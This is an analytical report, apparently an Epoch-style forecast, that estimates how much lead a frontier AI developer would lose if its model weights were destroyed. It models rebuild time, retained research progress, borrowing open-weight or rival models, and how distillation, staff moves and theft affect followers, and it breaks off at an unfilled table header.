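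Anthropic would have had less than four weeks to rebuild before losing its lead over OpenAI, and all three delays are longer than that. By October the lead was gone. *The Epoch Brief* for October 23 (Mantell and Stewart 2026) puts Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both at 169, GPT-6.1 Sol at 168 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166. With G at zero, the leader falls behind on the first day of the rebuild.

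Anthropic could have spent six months rebuilding and still been ahead of Z.ai. Kimi K3, also Chinese, was much closer, and its row matches the worked example. A negative figure in that row means the leader could download a better model than the one it had rebuilt.

Fable 5.2's score of 174 changes these figures a great deal. If Moonshot had kept gaining 14 points a year after Kimi K3, it would have been at about 162 on November 9, about 12 points behind. A leader that lost Fable 5.2's weights that day would have had about ten months to rebuild them before Moonshot caught up. If the rebuild took six months, the leader would still have been 5 points ahead. The gap was similar on Epoch AI's cybersecurity version of the index in October, when the best open-weight model scored 160 and the best closed models scored 171.

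### Mistakes that change the answer

In the worked example, using the backward-looking gap to predict when the follower overtakes the leader gives a date a month too early. When the follower is improving faster, this method makes the leader look safer than it is. Suppose OpenAI, gaining 14 points a year, lost a model that was five points ahead of Anthropic's, while Anthropic gained 25 points a year, the higher estimate of its pace. The backward-looking gap would be 4.3 months and the forward-looking gap 2.4 months, so a three-month rebuild would look safe, but OpenAI would lose its lead.

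Many published gaps are given only in months, so the analyst has to multiply them by the pace at which the leader covered those points to get G. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed US ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. It also found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, against 6 a year for models without reasoning. Seven months is therefore about 8 points at the recent pace and 3.5 at the old one.

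On July 15, Moonshot's best model, Kimi K2.6, scored 151.0, which was 11.5 points behind Fable 5. A day later Moonshot was 5 points behind. For a six-month rebuild, the formula gives a lead of 4.5 points with the first gap and a deficit of 2 with the second, but Moonshot had not improved by six points overnight. A better estimate for July 15 assumes steady progress between releases and adds the points Moonshot had probably gained since it released Kimi K2.6 in April. At 14 points a year, 2.8 months of progress adds 3.3 points, which reduces the gap to about 8 points and leaves a lead of about 1 point after the rebuild.

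The end of the rebuild has the same problem. The four releases that raised Moonshot's best score between November 2025 and July 2026 came a little under three months apart and added 5.5, 2.1, 2.8 and 6.3 points. A three-month rebuild would usually span one such release. In the worked example, where the formula gives a lead of 1.5 points, the smallest of those gains would leave the leader 3 points ahead and the largest would leave it 1 point behind. Google made a larger jump in September, from 157 with Gemini 3.8 Flash early in the month to 166 with Gemini 4 Argon, which went to selected partners on September 30. At 14 points a year, those nine points would have taken almost eight months.

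An analyst estimating the lead after a rebuild can count the same advantage twice. Suppose the leader in the worked example has better training methods that would either add 4.5 points to a six-month rebuild or cut the rebuild to four months. The first choice leaves it 2.5 points ahead and the second 0.3. An analyst who enters both u = 4.5 and D = 4 gets a lead of 4.8 points, which the leader cannot have. An analyst can also count a slowdown among followers twice. The formula for the lead after the rebuild already uses f, the slower pace, so the (f0 − f) × D term belongs only in the lost lead.

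**Mixing editions of the index** can distort the gap, because the newest scores change too. According to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch AI first scored GPT-6 Astra at 166, when Claude Fable 5.1 had 164. By October 23 the scores were 169 and 166. Subtracting Fable 5.1's old score from Astra's new one gives a gap of 5 points instead of 3, which would add 1.7 months to a forward-looking gap at 14 points a year.

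### Which input moves the answer most

The next table starts from the six-month case in the worked example, where the leader loses 9 points of lead and ends 2 points behind. Each row changes only one input from that case.

| Input | Range | Lead afterwards | Lost lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rebuild delay, D | 3 to 12 months | +1.5 to −9 | 4.5 to 18 |
| Follower's pace during the rebuild, f, with f0 fixed at 14 | 10 to 25 | 0 to −7.5 | 7 to 14.5 |
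| Gap at the moment of loss, G | 2 to 8 points | −5 to +1 | 9 throughout |
| Retained progress, u | None to half of normal progress | −2 to +2.5 | 9 to 4.5 |
| Leader's normal pace, p | 14 to 25 | −2 throughout | 7 to 12.5 |

The delay matters most on both measures, though that depends partly on the ranges, which are judgments. If the leader could retain all of its normal progress, it would end 7 points ahead with no lost lead, and u would matter nearly as much as D.

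The range for f is wide to allow for sudden changes of pace. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts by a pseudonymous writer, points out that OpenAI's pace on the ECI roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. If a follower's pace doubled from 14 to 28 points a year on the day of the loss, it would close a five-point gap in just over two months instead of 4.3.

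A one-point error in G is equivalent to about 26 days of rebuilding. The error in G may be smaller than the uncertainty ranges of single scores suggest. Epoch AI now calculates the chance that one model is more capable than another. Bogaart and colleagues report a 99% chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Fable 5.1, although the two were only 3 points apart in October, and a 72% chance that it is more capable than Opus 5.5, which had the same rounded score as Astra that month.

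The leader's pace is the most uncertain input, though it affects only the lost lead. It could be above 25 points a year. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, fitted a trend to Anthropic's models on Anthropic's own version of the index. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) gives the slope of that trend as 29 points a year. Anthropic's scale may not match Epoch AI's point for point, but if it did, the leader would lose 14.5 points of its lead during a six-month rebuild.

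These figures are all averages, and a single model can land well above or below them. Epoch AI extended its trend line past its last data point, from June, and calculated a 90% range for the next record-setting model. For mid-November, the trend line was at 168 and the range ran from 164.5 to 174. Fable 5.2 scored at the top of that range. If a follower's next model can miss its trend by as much, an analyst should treat any lead or deficit of less than about five points as too close to call. In the worked example, that leaves the three-month and six-month results uncertain, and only the twelve-month rebuild clearly puts the leader behind.

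## Add back what the leader keeps or can borrow

Retained progress, the u in the formula, can't be negative, because the rebuild lasts until the developer has a model as good as the one it lost. A disappointing training run makes D longer and leaves u at zero. At most, u is roughly the progress the leader would have made anyway, p × D.

That limit comes from the overlap between training runs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) assumes that a new run takes about three months, so a model that has just finished training uses methods that are three months old. If the leader loses such a model and immediately starts a new run with everything its researchers have learned since, three months later it has a model that uses research up to the day of the loss. If the leader always has a run under way, its best model by then would have used the same research even without the loss. At 18 points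 a year, u is then 4.5 points and the lost lead is zero, although the leader has gone three months without its best model.

A real leader would fall short of this because its research would slow down after the loss, and it might not risk putting every new idea into one run. Estimating u therefore requires judging how fast research continues and how much of it reaches the rebuilt model.

### What survives

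Most of a leading developer's computing goes to experiments, according to Epoch AI. Even MiniMax and Z.ai, which have far less computing power than the US leaders, spend much more of it on experiments than on final training runs. The experiments show which methods work, and the leader keeps that knowledge when its weights are destroyed. Outsiders need time to work it out. After the release of AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team needed almost seven months to come close to reproducing it from limited public information.

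Research that the leader had finished but not yet used adds to u, but the recipe for the lost model doesn't, since it only returns the leader to its old level. Three months of unused research is worth up to 4.5 points, and it is easiest to use if the leader has already planned its next model. Anthropic had such a plan in November 2026, when it postponed pre-training its next model until January. A company that lost its weights at that stage could train the new model instead of rebuilding the old one.

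The leader may also have saved a great deal of the lost model's writing, which it can use to train the new model. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) are enough to transfer much of DeepSeek-R1's ability to another model, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. A leader with a comparable archive could recover old skills faster, though its privacy promises would limit its use of customers' conversations.

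The leader also keeps its computers, and losing the weights frees some of them. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an invented example of a developer that uses 64% of its computing for capabilities research, 19% for serving customers and 4% for the classifiers that screen customers' requests. With no model to serve, the developer could put the last two shares, 23% of its computing, to other uses. If the training rerun took a third of the research share, or about 21% of all computing, experiments could move to the freed chips and continue at nearly their normal scale. But a leader that served a borrowed model to keep its customers would need those chips to run it.

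The leader could in principle rent more AI computing power. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's total.

The leader can be less sure of keeping its staff. They know things that aren't written down in any recipe, and rivals already pay very large sums to hire researchers away from one another. A company with no product and an uncertain future would lose some of its staff.

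### When the rerun takes computers from experiments

If the extra chips for a three-month rerun come from experiments, the leader gets its model back sooner and learns less in the meantime.

Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026) reports a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress is proportional to research labor to the power 0.55 times research computing to the power 0.45. Barlark is a blog written by an AI system, and the post summarizes someone else's argument, so the formula is good only for rough figures. With half the usual computing, research would run at 73% of its normal speed, and with a quarter, at 54%. A leader that cut research computing to a quarter for three months would lose about 2 of the 4.5 points it would normally gain.

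The damage could be larger, because the formula assumes that extra labor can make up for missing computers. An Anthropic researcher quoted in the post reported being "only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". For someone in that position, more labor would do little to replace the missing computers.

### Starting from another developer's model

A developer with no weights can download the best open-weight model the same day. Its worst position is therefore close to the open-weight level, which Epoch AI put 8 points below the best closed models in May 2026.

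Open-weight models also limit the rebuild delay. They reach the lost model's level after about seven months if the gap is 8 points, or about ten if it is 12 points, as in November 2026. The leader then has a replacement even if its own rerun has failed. A full twelve-month rebuild therefore assumes that the leader can't or won't use the open-weight model, or that open-weight developers slow down.

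Borrowing a model makes a large difference in the July 2026 example. Without retained progress, a twelve-month rebuild left Anthropic 13 points behind OpenAI. But Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 4.4 points behind OpenAI's best model, and Moonshot and OpenAI were improving at about the same pace. By switching to each new Moonshot model, Anthropic could have stayed within about 4 or 5 points of OpenAI throughout the rebuild, apart from jumps at each release.

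The leader could also train the downloaded model further. The best-documented example is Cursor, a coding tool. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor's researchers started from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 and continued its pre-training on data that was mostly code. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model's successful attempts at coding tasks, in a setting that closely copied Cursor's own product.

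The table gives the percentage scores in Cursor's tests, except that the Terminal-Bench score for Opus 4.6 comes from a public leaderboard.

| Model | CursorBench (Cursor's private test) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2.5, the starting point | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 |

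The largest gain is on the test that Cursor wrote from its own engineers' work, and that test resembles the tasks Cursor used for training. Moonshot reported a score of 73.0 for Kimi K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual, and using that score as the baseline would leave almost no gain.

Two months later, Cursor built a better model from the same weights. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model again starts from Kimi K2.5 but was trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*, 85% of the computing budget went to Cursor's additional training, and the result matched Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual and CursorBench. Outside testing partly supports this. DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 came third on Artificial Analysis's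 index of coding agents.

In coding, a company with much less computing power than the leaders nearly caught up with them by training an open-weight model further. A leader with better training methods and more chips might do the same in several fields. The coding scores don't convert into ECI points, so the gain in general ability is a guess. If further training closed half of an 8-point gap, the wait for a model as good as the lost one would fall from about seven months to three and a half, provided the training was finished by then.

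Cursor has since moved on from the open-weight base. It said in the spring that a shortage of computing power was holding it back. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reports that its next model is training from scratch with ten to twenty times the computing power of earlier ones, and should work beyond coding. A borrowed model seems likely to help a leader temporarily too, but not to replace the rerun.

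Building on a borrowed model can fail in several ways. The leader's training software and methods fit its own models, and Cursor put much of its engineering work into adapting its system to the design of Kimi K2.5, the model it built Composer 2 on. Further training can't change a borrowed model's size. Cursor's researchers think Composer 2 is probably smaller than closed models of similar ability, and Epoch AI notes that smaller models tend to do worse at recalling facts. The weights also come without the training data, so the leader can't check what the model learned or easily fix a weakness that began in pre-training.

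Licenses are another obstacle. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, found that new Chinese licenses require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Moonshot described Cursor's use of Kimi K2.5 as an "authorized commercial partnership" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The committees add that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. People would still have the weights they had already downloaded, but the open-weight models available to a US leader would stop improving.

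Trust may matter most. The committees warn that Chinese models can differ in behavior and security in ways that ordinary tests miss. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anysphere told them it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk. A leader that suspected a Chinese attack would be even more reluctant to build on a Chinese model. The committees found no US open-weight model that competes on price and performance, so a leader that refused Chinese models would start from a lower level.

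The leader could instead pay for access to a rival's closed model, which is probably better. It could sell that model inside its own products, but it could not train the weights freely. Training its own model on the rival's outputs, known as distillation, takes less computing than learning the same skills from scratch, and Epoch AI guesses several times less. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of outputs to build competing models, and Epoch AI doubts that copying outputs can replace large-scale reinforcement learning.

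### Customers

Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in July 2026, according to a Financial Times report that Willison summarized, or about $5.4 billion a month. At that rate, a company with nothing to sell for six months would lose about $32 billion in revenue, and more if it had been growing. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that Anthropic's annualized revenue had more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026.

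The same Financial Times report credited the July launch of GPT-5.6 with a 35% rise in OpenAI's annualized revenue so far that quarter. But it also reported that Anthropic's best model was struggling to attract users while cheaper tools did well. Many customers don't need the strongest model, so a leader that could quickly offer a decent borrowed one would keep some of them.

Large customers that switch to another supplier during an outage may be slow to return. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The work of switching normally helps a supplier keep its customers, but customers who had already left would have to do that work again to come back.

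Lost revenue has little effect on u in a three-month rebuild, because the chips are already in place, but it matters more over a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) points out that the largest developers plan computing projects that cost far more than their current profits. Investors would be less willing to fund these projects if the leader had no model to sell, so it would return with fewer computers than it had planned.

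### AI research assistants

Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to the company's securities filing. Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. That estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

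Neither figure measures how much research would slow without Claude. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog called the share of work done by AI a relatively useless measure, because having AI changes which work a company does. Without Claude, staff might never write much of that code. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is more useful. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company thought AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. By that estimate, research without any AI help would have continued at more than half its August speed. That fraction has probably fallen since, because Claude's share of the work was rising quickly.

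While it rebuilds, the leader could use a rival's best public model. That model is likely to be only weeks behind the lost one, so it could replace most of the lost ability. But the leader would have to show its code and research plans to a competitor, which could refuse the leader as a customer and would keep its strongest unreleased models for itself.

An open-weight model runs on the leader's own computers and avoids those problems, but it is several months behind. Anthropic's record gives a rough idea of how much those months matter for different kinds of work. In June 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* put Claude's share of the code at 80%, so an older model could still write most of it. The loss is larger for choosing the next step in a research project. At difficult points in real projects, Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the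 time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The loss is largest for leading whole pieces of research, where Claude's share rose from below 1% to 26% in six months. Some of the rise probably came from better tools and from staff handing over more work, and the leader would keep both.

Reasonable guesses are that research would run at about 70% of normal speed with open-weight assistants and 90% with a rival's model. The 70% is between full speed and the floor of about half speed.

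### Values for u

The low value of u is zero, for a leader that exactly repeats its old recipe because it can't risk a failed run. Its researchers may still learn a lot, but the leader won't use their improvements until the next model.

Each of the other two values is the product of three fractions. The third, the share of research that reaches the rebuilt model, has the least evidence behind it. A developer must settle its pre-training methods before the run starts but can change post-training until near the end. Each untested method raises the risk that the run fails.

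| | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research assistants | Open-weight model, 70% of normal speed | Rival's model, 90% |
| Computers left for experiments | Half, 73% of normal speed | Three quarters, 88% |
| Share of research that reaches the rebuilt model | Two thirds | 85% |
| Retained share of normal progress | About one third | About two thirds |

The next table applies these shares to the leader in the worked example.

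| Rebuild delay | u, low | u, middle | u, high | Lead afterwards, low / middle / high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | +1.5 / +3 / +4.5 |
| 6 months | 0 | 3 | 6 | −2 / +1 / +4 |
| 12 months | 0 | 6 | 12 | −9 / −3 / +3 |

The high value suits a leader that had its next model planned, can buy a rival's help and doesn't use its better methods to shorten the run. It is implausible for a twelve-month rebuild, because a leader missing training data and software tools can't do research at nearly full speed either. The low and middle values are safer there, and the open-weight level is the lower limit if the leader is willing to use an open-weight model.

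## Estimate how fast followers move during the rebuild

The worked example assumed that the follower keeps its normal pace while the leader rebuilds, so f equals f0. That assumption is wrong if the follower's pace depends partly on the leader. Developers learn from one another through papers, staff who change jobs, released products, copied outputs and theft, a process called diffusion. If the loss of the weights interrupted diffusion, followers would slow down, f would fall below f0, and the leader would lose less of its lead during the rebuild.

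Followers already have some of the leader's know-how when the weights are destroyed. After that, they can't learn anything that requires the leader's model to be running, but the leader still has its staff, code and unpublished papers, and followers keep learning from those.

### Papers and released products

Followers learn the leader's ideas after a delay, so they may still be absorbing old ones well into the rebuild. In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published data from 100 American firms showing that, on average, rivals knew about a firm's development decisions within 12 to 18 months and knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year. A follower that learned this slowly could spend an entire twelve-month rebuild learning what the leader knew before the loss.

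AI know-how has spread faster. An academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 in seven months while knowing only the outline of its design. Google DeepMind didn't publish the exact architecture and training methods until the day the team's own system, RoseTTAFold, came out. According to Epoch AI, RoseTTAFold trained for four weeks on 64 chips and scored 80.3% on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2.

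Several developers released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, some using several times less training computation. Epoch AI also repeats a rumor that Anthropic had reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI announced it. One explanation is that a release proves something can be done, so rivals put effort into it that they would not have risked before. They still have that proof after the model is destroyed, along with the test results and notes they made while it was available.

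Followers lose the chance to test the model further, and they lose whatever the leader would have released during the rebuild. The second loss could matter over a year. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and reinforcement learning took off. If the leader would have found the next method of that importance, followers would get it late. But Epoch AI credits modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models to OpenAI and Google, so the next such method could easily come from a developer that still has its weights.

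Followers would still have new papers to learn from during the rebuild. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that DeepMind holds back some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI for six months. If the leader had the same rule, its papers on work from before the loss would still be coming out at the end of a six-month rebuild. Followers also learn from one another's papers. DeepSeek, for example, published a cheaper design for the part of a model that relates words to each other, and a reinforcement learning method that other developers can use.

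An estimate from economics suggests how much followers would slow if the leader published nothing. Epoch AI cites a finding that a company's market value rises by 2% to 3% when firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. Market value is a poor stand-in for how fast AI models improve, but if the same ratio held and the leader did a third of the research that a follower learns from, the follower would slow by 7% to 10%. A follower that normally gains 14 points a year would then gain about half a point less in six months.

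### Researchers who change employers

Zeki Data, a UK company, used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten AI companies. Nolan reports its figures from August 2026. Of the people who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Thirteen of the AlphaFold 2 paper's 29 authors have left DeepMind.

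Much of this movement has been toward Anthropic. Fortune (2025) reported figures from the investment firm SignalFire showing that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to move the other way. For DeepMind the ratio was almost 11 to 1. Zeki found that Anthropic hired 22 people for each one who left in 2025, against 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. If Anthropic were the leader in this scenario, its rivals would have learned much less from its former staff by the day of the loss than it had learned from theirs.

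Chinese developers gain less from hiring researchers away from US labs. Tencent hired Vinces Yao from OpenAI in December 2025, and Yicai's *China's Tencent Hires Second Former OpenAI Researcher to LLM Department, Source Says* reported another hire the following July. Epoch AI notes that most Chinese AI researchers who go to US institutions stay there, and that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living.

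More staff would leave after the loss. Thinking Machines, a startup founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion in 2025. In January 2026 it still had its weights and its money, but it lost several researchers within days, some of them to OpenAI (Fortune, 2026). Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that one attraction of OpenAI and Anthropic was stock that had not yet been listed. That attraction would weaken at a company that had just lost its main product.

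Employees who leave know the training recipe, including the ideas that failed, which papers rarely mention, so they can save a follower some experiments. This helps a developer several months behind the most, but most leavers probably join companies that are only weeks behind. Noncompete agreements would also delay the help. A researcher bound for six months could not help a rival until a six-month rebuild was over.

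Departures also slow the rebuild. Zeki estimates that Anthropic's research and engineering staff grows 152% a year and OpenAI's 97%. If those rates applied in 2025, the hiring ratios imply that Anthropic lost about 7% of its starting staff that year and OpenAI about 21%. If a leader lost a fifth of its researchers in six months, about twice OpenAI's rate, its research would continue at 88% of its earlier speed. This uses the previous section's formula for research speed, which raises labor to the power 0.55. The middle estimate of u for a six-month rebuild would then fall from 3 points to about 2.7.

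The formula treats researchers as interchangeable, though only a small group has experience training the best models. If the people who ran pre-training left together, the rebuild could take longer. In the worked example, each extra month reduces the remaining lead by 1.2 points, so a three-month delay would reduce it about ten times as much as the slower research would.

### Distillation

Of the ways followers can catch up, training on the leader's outputs depends most directly on the leader's weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it said the developers had used resellers.

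In June the company made a larger accusation. It told two US senators in a letter that operators affiliated with Alibaba had collected more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5, or about 650,000 a day (Freifeld, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, 2026).

In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists the US models that the agencies think each company used:

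- DeepSeek used Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok.
- Moonshot used Claude and GPT.
- Alibaba used Claude and GPT-5.
- Z.ai used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus.

The agencies wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying Beijing directed them. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations an attack on China's AI development.

If these accounts are right, the loss of one company's weights would interrupt distillation only briefly. At least four of the six developers were already using models from more than one US company. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. According to the advisory, operators also switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one. Epoch AI describes an older analysis of the words that models overuse. It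 suggests that DeepSeek moved from training on OpenAI's outputs to Gemini's, though Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give it.

Followers also keep the answers they have collected, even if the model that produced them disappears. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because one expensive query can be reused many times. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs* (2026), which carries the Reuters investigation, reports that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

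However, changing teachers takes some work. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, warns in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that a teacher's outputs sometimes make the student worse, for reasons researchers don't expect. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he adds that teams with fully open recipes have struggled to adapt them to the strongest teachers, and that a smaller model is often a better teacher. A follower might therefore lose some weeks adjusting its data.

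### How much distillation explains

People who know the industry disagree about how much Chinese developers would slow down without US models to copy. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese developers have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the developers' operations said distillation was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The September advisory calls distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* reports that Chinese papers document a deliberate effort to copy the step-by-step reasoning of US models, which is among the most expensive abilities to develop.

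Losing access to a leader's model may not slow followers much, because copied answers help mainly with one stage of training. After pre-training, developers show a model many examples of good answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning, and copied answers are useful there. The model then practices on tasks whose answers a program can check, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever worked. This practice has to use the model's own attempts, because the model learns from the situations its own choices lead to. A writer at the AI company Zyphra argues in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) that the large gains now come from this practice, and that cutting off access to US models would not slow Chinese developers much. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 by practice alone, with no copied reasoning to start from, although that version was less efficient and behaved a little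 oddly.

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) similarly explains that a model trained only to imitate does badly as a task gets longer, because it has not learned to recover from its own mistakes. Imitation can still raise benchmark scores, so a follower may look closer to the leader than it is. The paper leaves open how long a leader's advantage lasts against copying.

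The amounts copied differ too much between developers for a single answer. Lambert considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude negligible. He estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, which could noticeably improve post-training. Olmo 3's entire fine-tuning set, by comparison, was about 20 billion tokens. He expects copying to help developers most in fields that are new to them, such as research-level physics, and thinks it is becoming less important overall as reinforcement learning grows. He also doubts that copying from Claude Fable 5 improved GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, because they came out too soon after it.

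None of these people is neutral. Anthropic supports export controls and argues that distillation undermines them. Zyphra itself trains on other companies' outputs. Reuters did not name its sources on either side.

Epoch AI tried to measure how much computing power a follower saves through distillation, which means training on another model's outputs. Its best evidence is the set of Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. R1 scored 97.3% on competition mathematics problems and 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. The largest of the Qwen models, which has about as many active weights as R1, scored 94.3% and 62.1%. The smallest scored 83.9% and 33.8%, so distillation transferred mathematical skill much better than scientific skill. Epoch AI guesses that, across many skills, distillation reduces the computing power a follower needs severalfold, but less than tenfold.

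That estimate can be turned into months. Epoch AI estimates that better methods already cut the computing power needed to train a given model about threefold a year. If a follower's computing power also triples each year, its effective resources grow ninefold, and a threefold saving is worth about six months of progress. A follower that lost every teacher and every saved answer on the same day would stand still for about six months before resuming its old pace. A follower that kept its saved answers and could use open-weight models as teachers might lose three months. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* likewise predicts a temporary setback, worse for independent companies such as Moonshot than for large technology companies with their own data.

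A setback of this kind happens once, so the analyst should subtract a fixed number of months from the follower's progress instead of lowering its pace for the whole rebuild. The two methods can give the same result for a six-month rebuild, because a three-month setback halves the average pace, but over twelve months the same setback reduces it by only a quarter.

### Theft

In 2024 the US Justice Department charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). A follower that has stolen code or training recipes can keep using them after the leader loses its weights. The leader's remaining code and recipes could also be stolen during the rebuild, when it may protect its systems less well because it is rushing to restore them.

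There are no public figures on how much theft speeds up a follower, so the estimate can't include a number for it. But if a follower had stolen a copy of the weights before the leader lost them, G would be zero on the first day, and the follower would have the leader's best model while the leader did not.

### Computing power

A follower's computers keep running while the leader rebuilds, but their capacity limits how much the follower can gain. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. The gap may be growing, since Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on computing was rising fourfold a year and had reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. Epoch AI also estimated that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, which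 belongs to SpaceX. On November 16, the US government said it would further restrict Chinese access to advanced chips.

Chinese developers have so few chips that they are unlikely to speed up much when the leader stops. They also couldn't use a newly copied method until their next training run.

Epoch AI also suspects that the capability gap between the US and China has stayed fairly steady because the computing gap has. If that is right, a Chinese developer's pace depends more on its own computing power than on its access to any one US model. But the evidence is thin, since the computing budgets of many Chinese companies are not public.

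If chip controls slow Chinese developers, they would do so whether or not the weights were destroyed, so the slowdown belongs in both f0 and f. It improves the leader's position after the rebuild but doesn't change how much of its lead the leader loses.

### Whether the followers slow down

If the leader is far ahead of everyone else and followers mostly copy, the followers will have nothing better to learn from once the leader's model is gone. They will slow down after using up their saved answers and the ideas that had already leaked. A developer that only copied would also stop near the level of the lost model, because copying can't take it past the leader. Even after a long rebuild, the leader would then be ahead by roughly the progress it had retained.

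The end of 2026 is different because several companies have models near the top. In mid-November, Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were at the top of Epoch AI's ECI. Fable 5.2 scored 174, and OpenAI's earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 169. Moonshot would have been at about 162 if it had kept its pace since July. A teacher only has to be better than its student, so Moonshot could lose access to Fable 5.2 and still learn from an OpenAI model 7 or more points above its own. OpenAI and Google rely mainly on their own research and computing power, which they would keep.

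A shutdown in June 2026 was something like a short trial of losing model weights. On June 12 the US government restricted Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 about two weeks later. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 four days after the shutdown. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, and scaling01 notes that it took third place on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. These releases are weak evidence that followers don't slow down, because both companies must have done most of the training before June 12, and Anthropic's older models stayed available.

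If an attack destroyed one US company's weights, the others might also limit access to their own models, whether or not the government asked them to. The September advisory already recommends that providers secretly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. These measures would leave Chinese developers with saved answers and open-weight models to distill from, even though several US models still existed.

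### Values for f

A setback of s months turns into an average pace for the rebuild:

- f = f0 × (1 − s ÷ D), with s and D both in months and s no longer than D

The next table applies this to the worked example, where the leader starts 5 points ahead and retains no progress, and the follower normally gains 14 points a year. The first row is an upper limit. It assumes the follower hires enough of the leader's researchers and wins enough of its customers to match the leader's old pace of 18 points a year.

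| What happens to the follower | f in a six-month rebuild | Lead after 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months | Lost lead after 6 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
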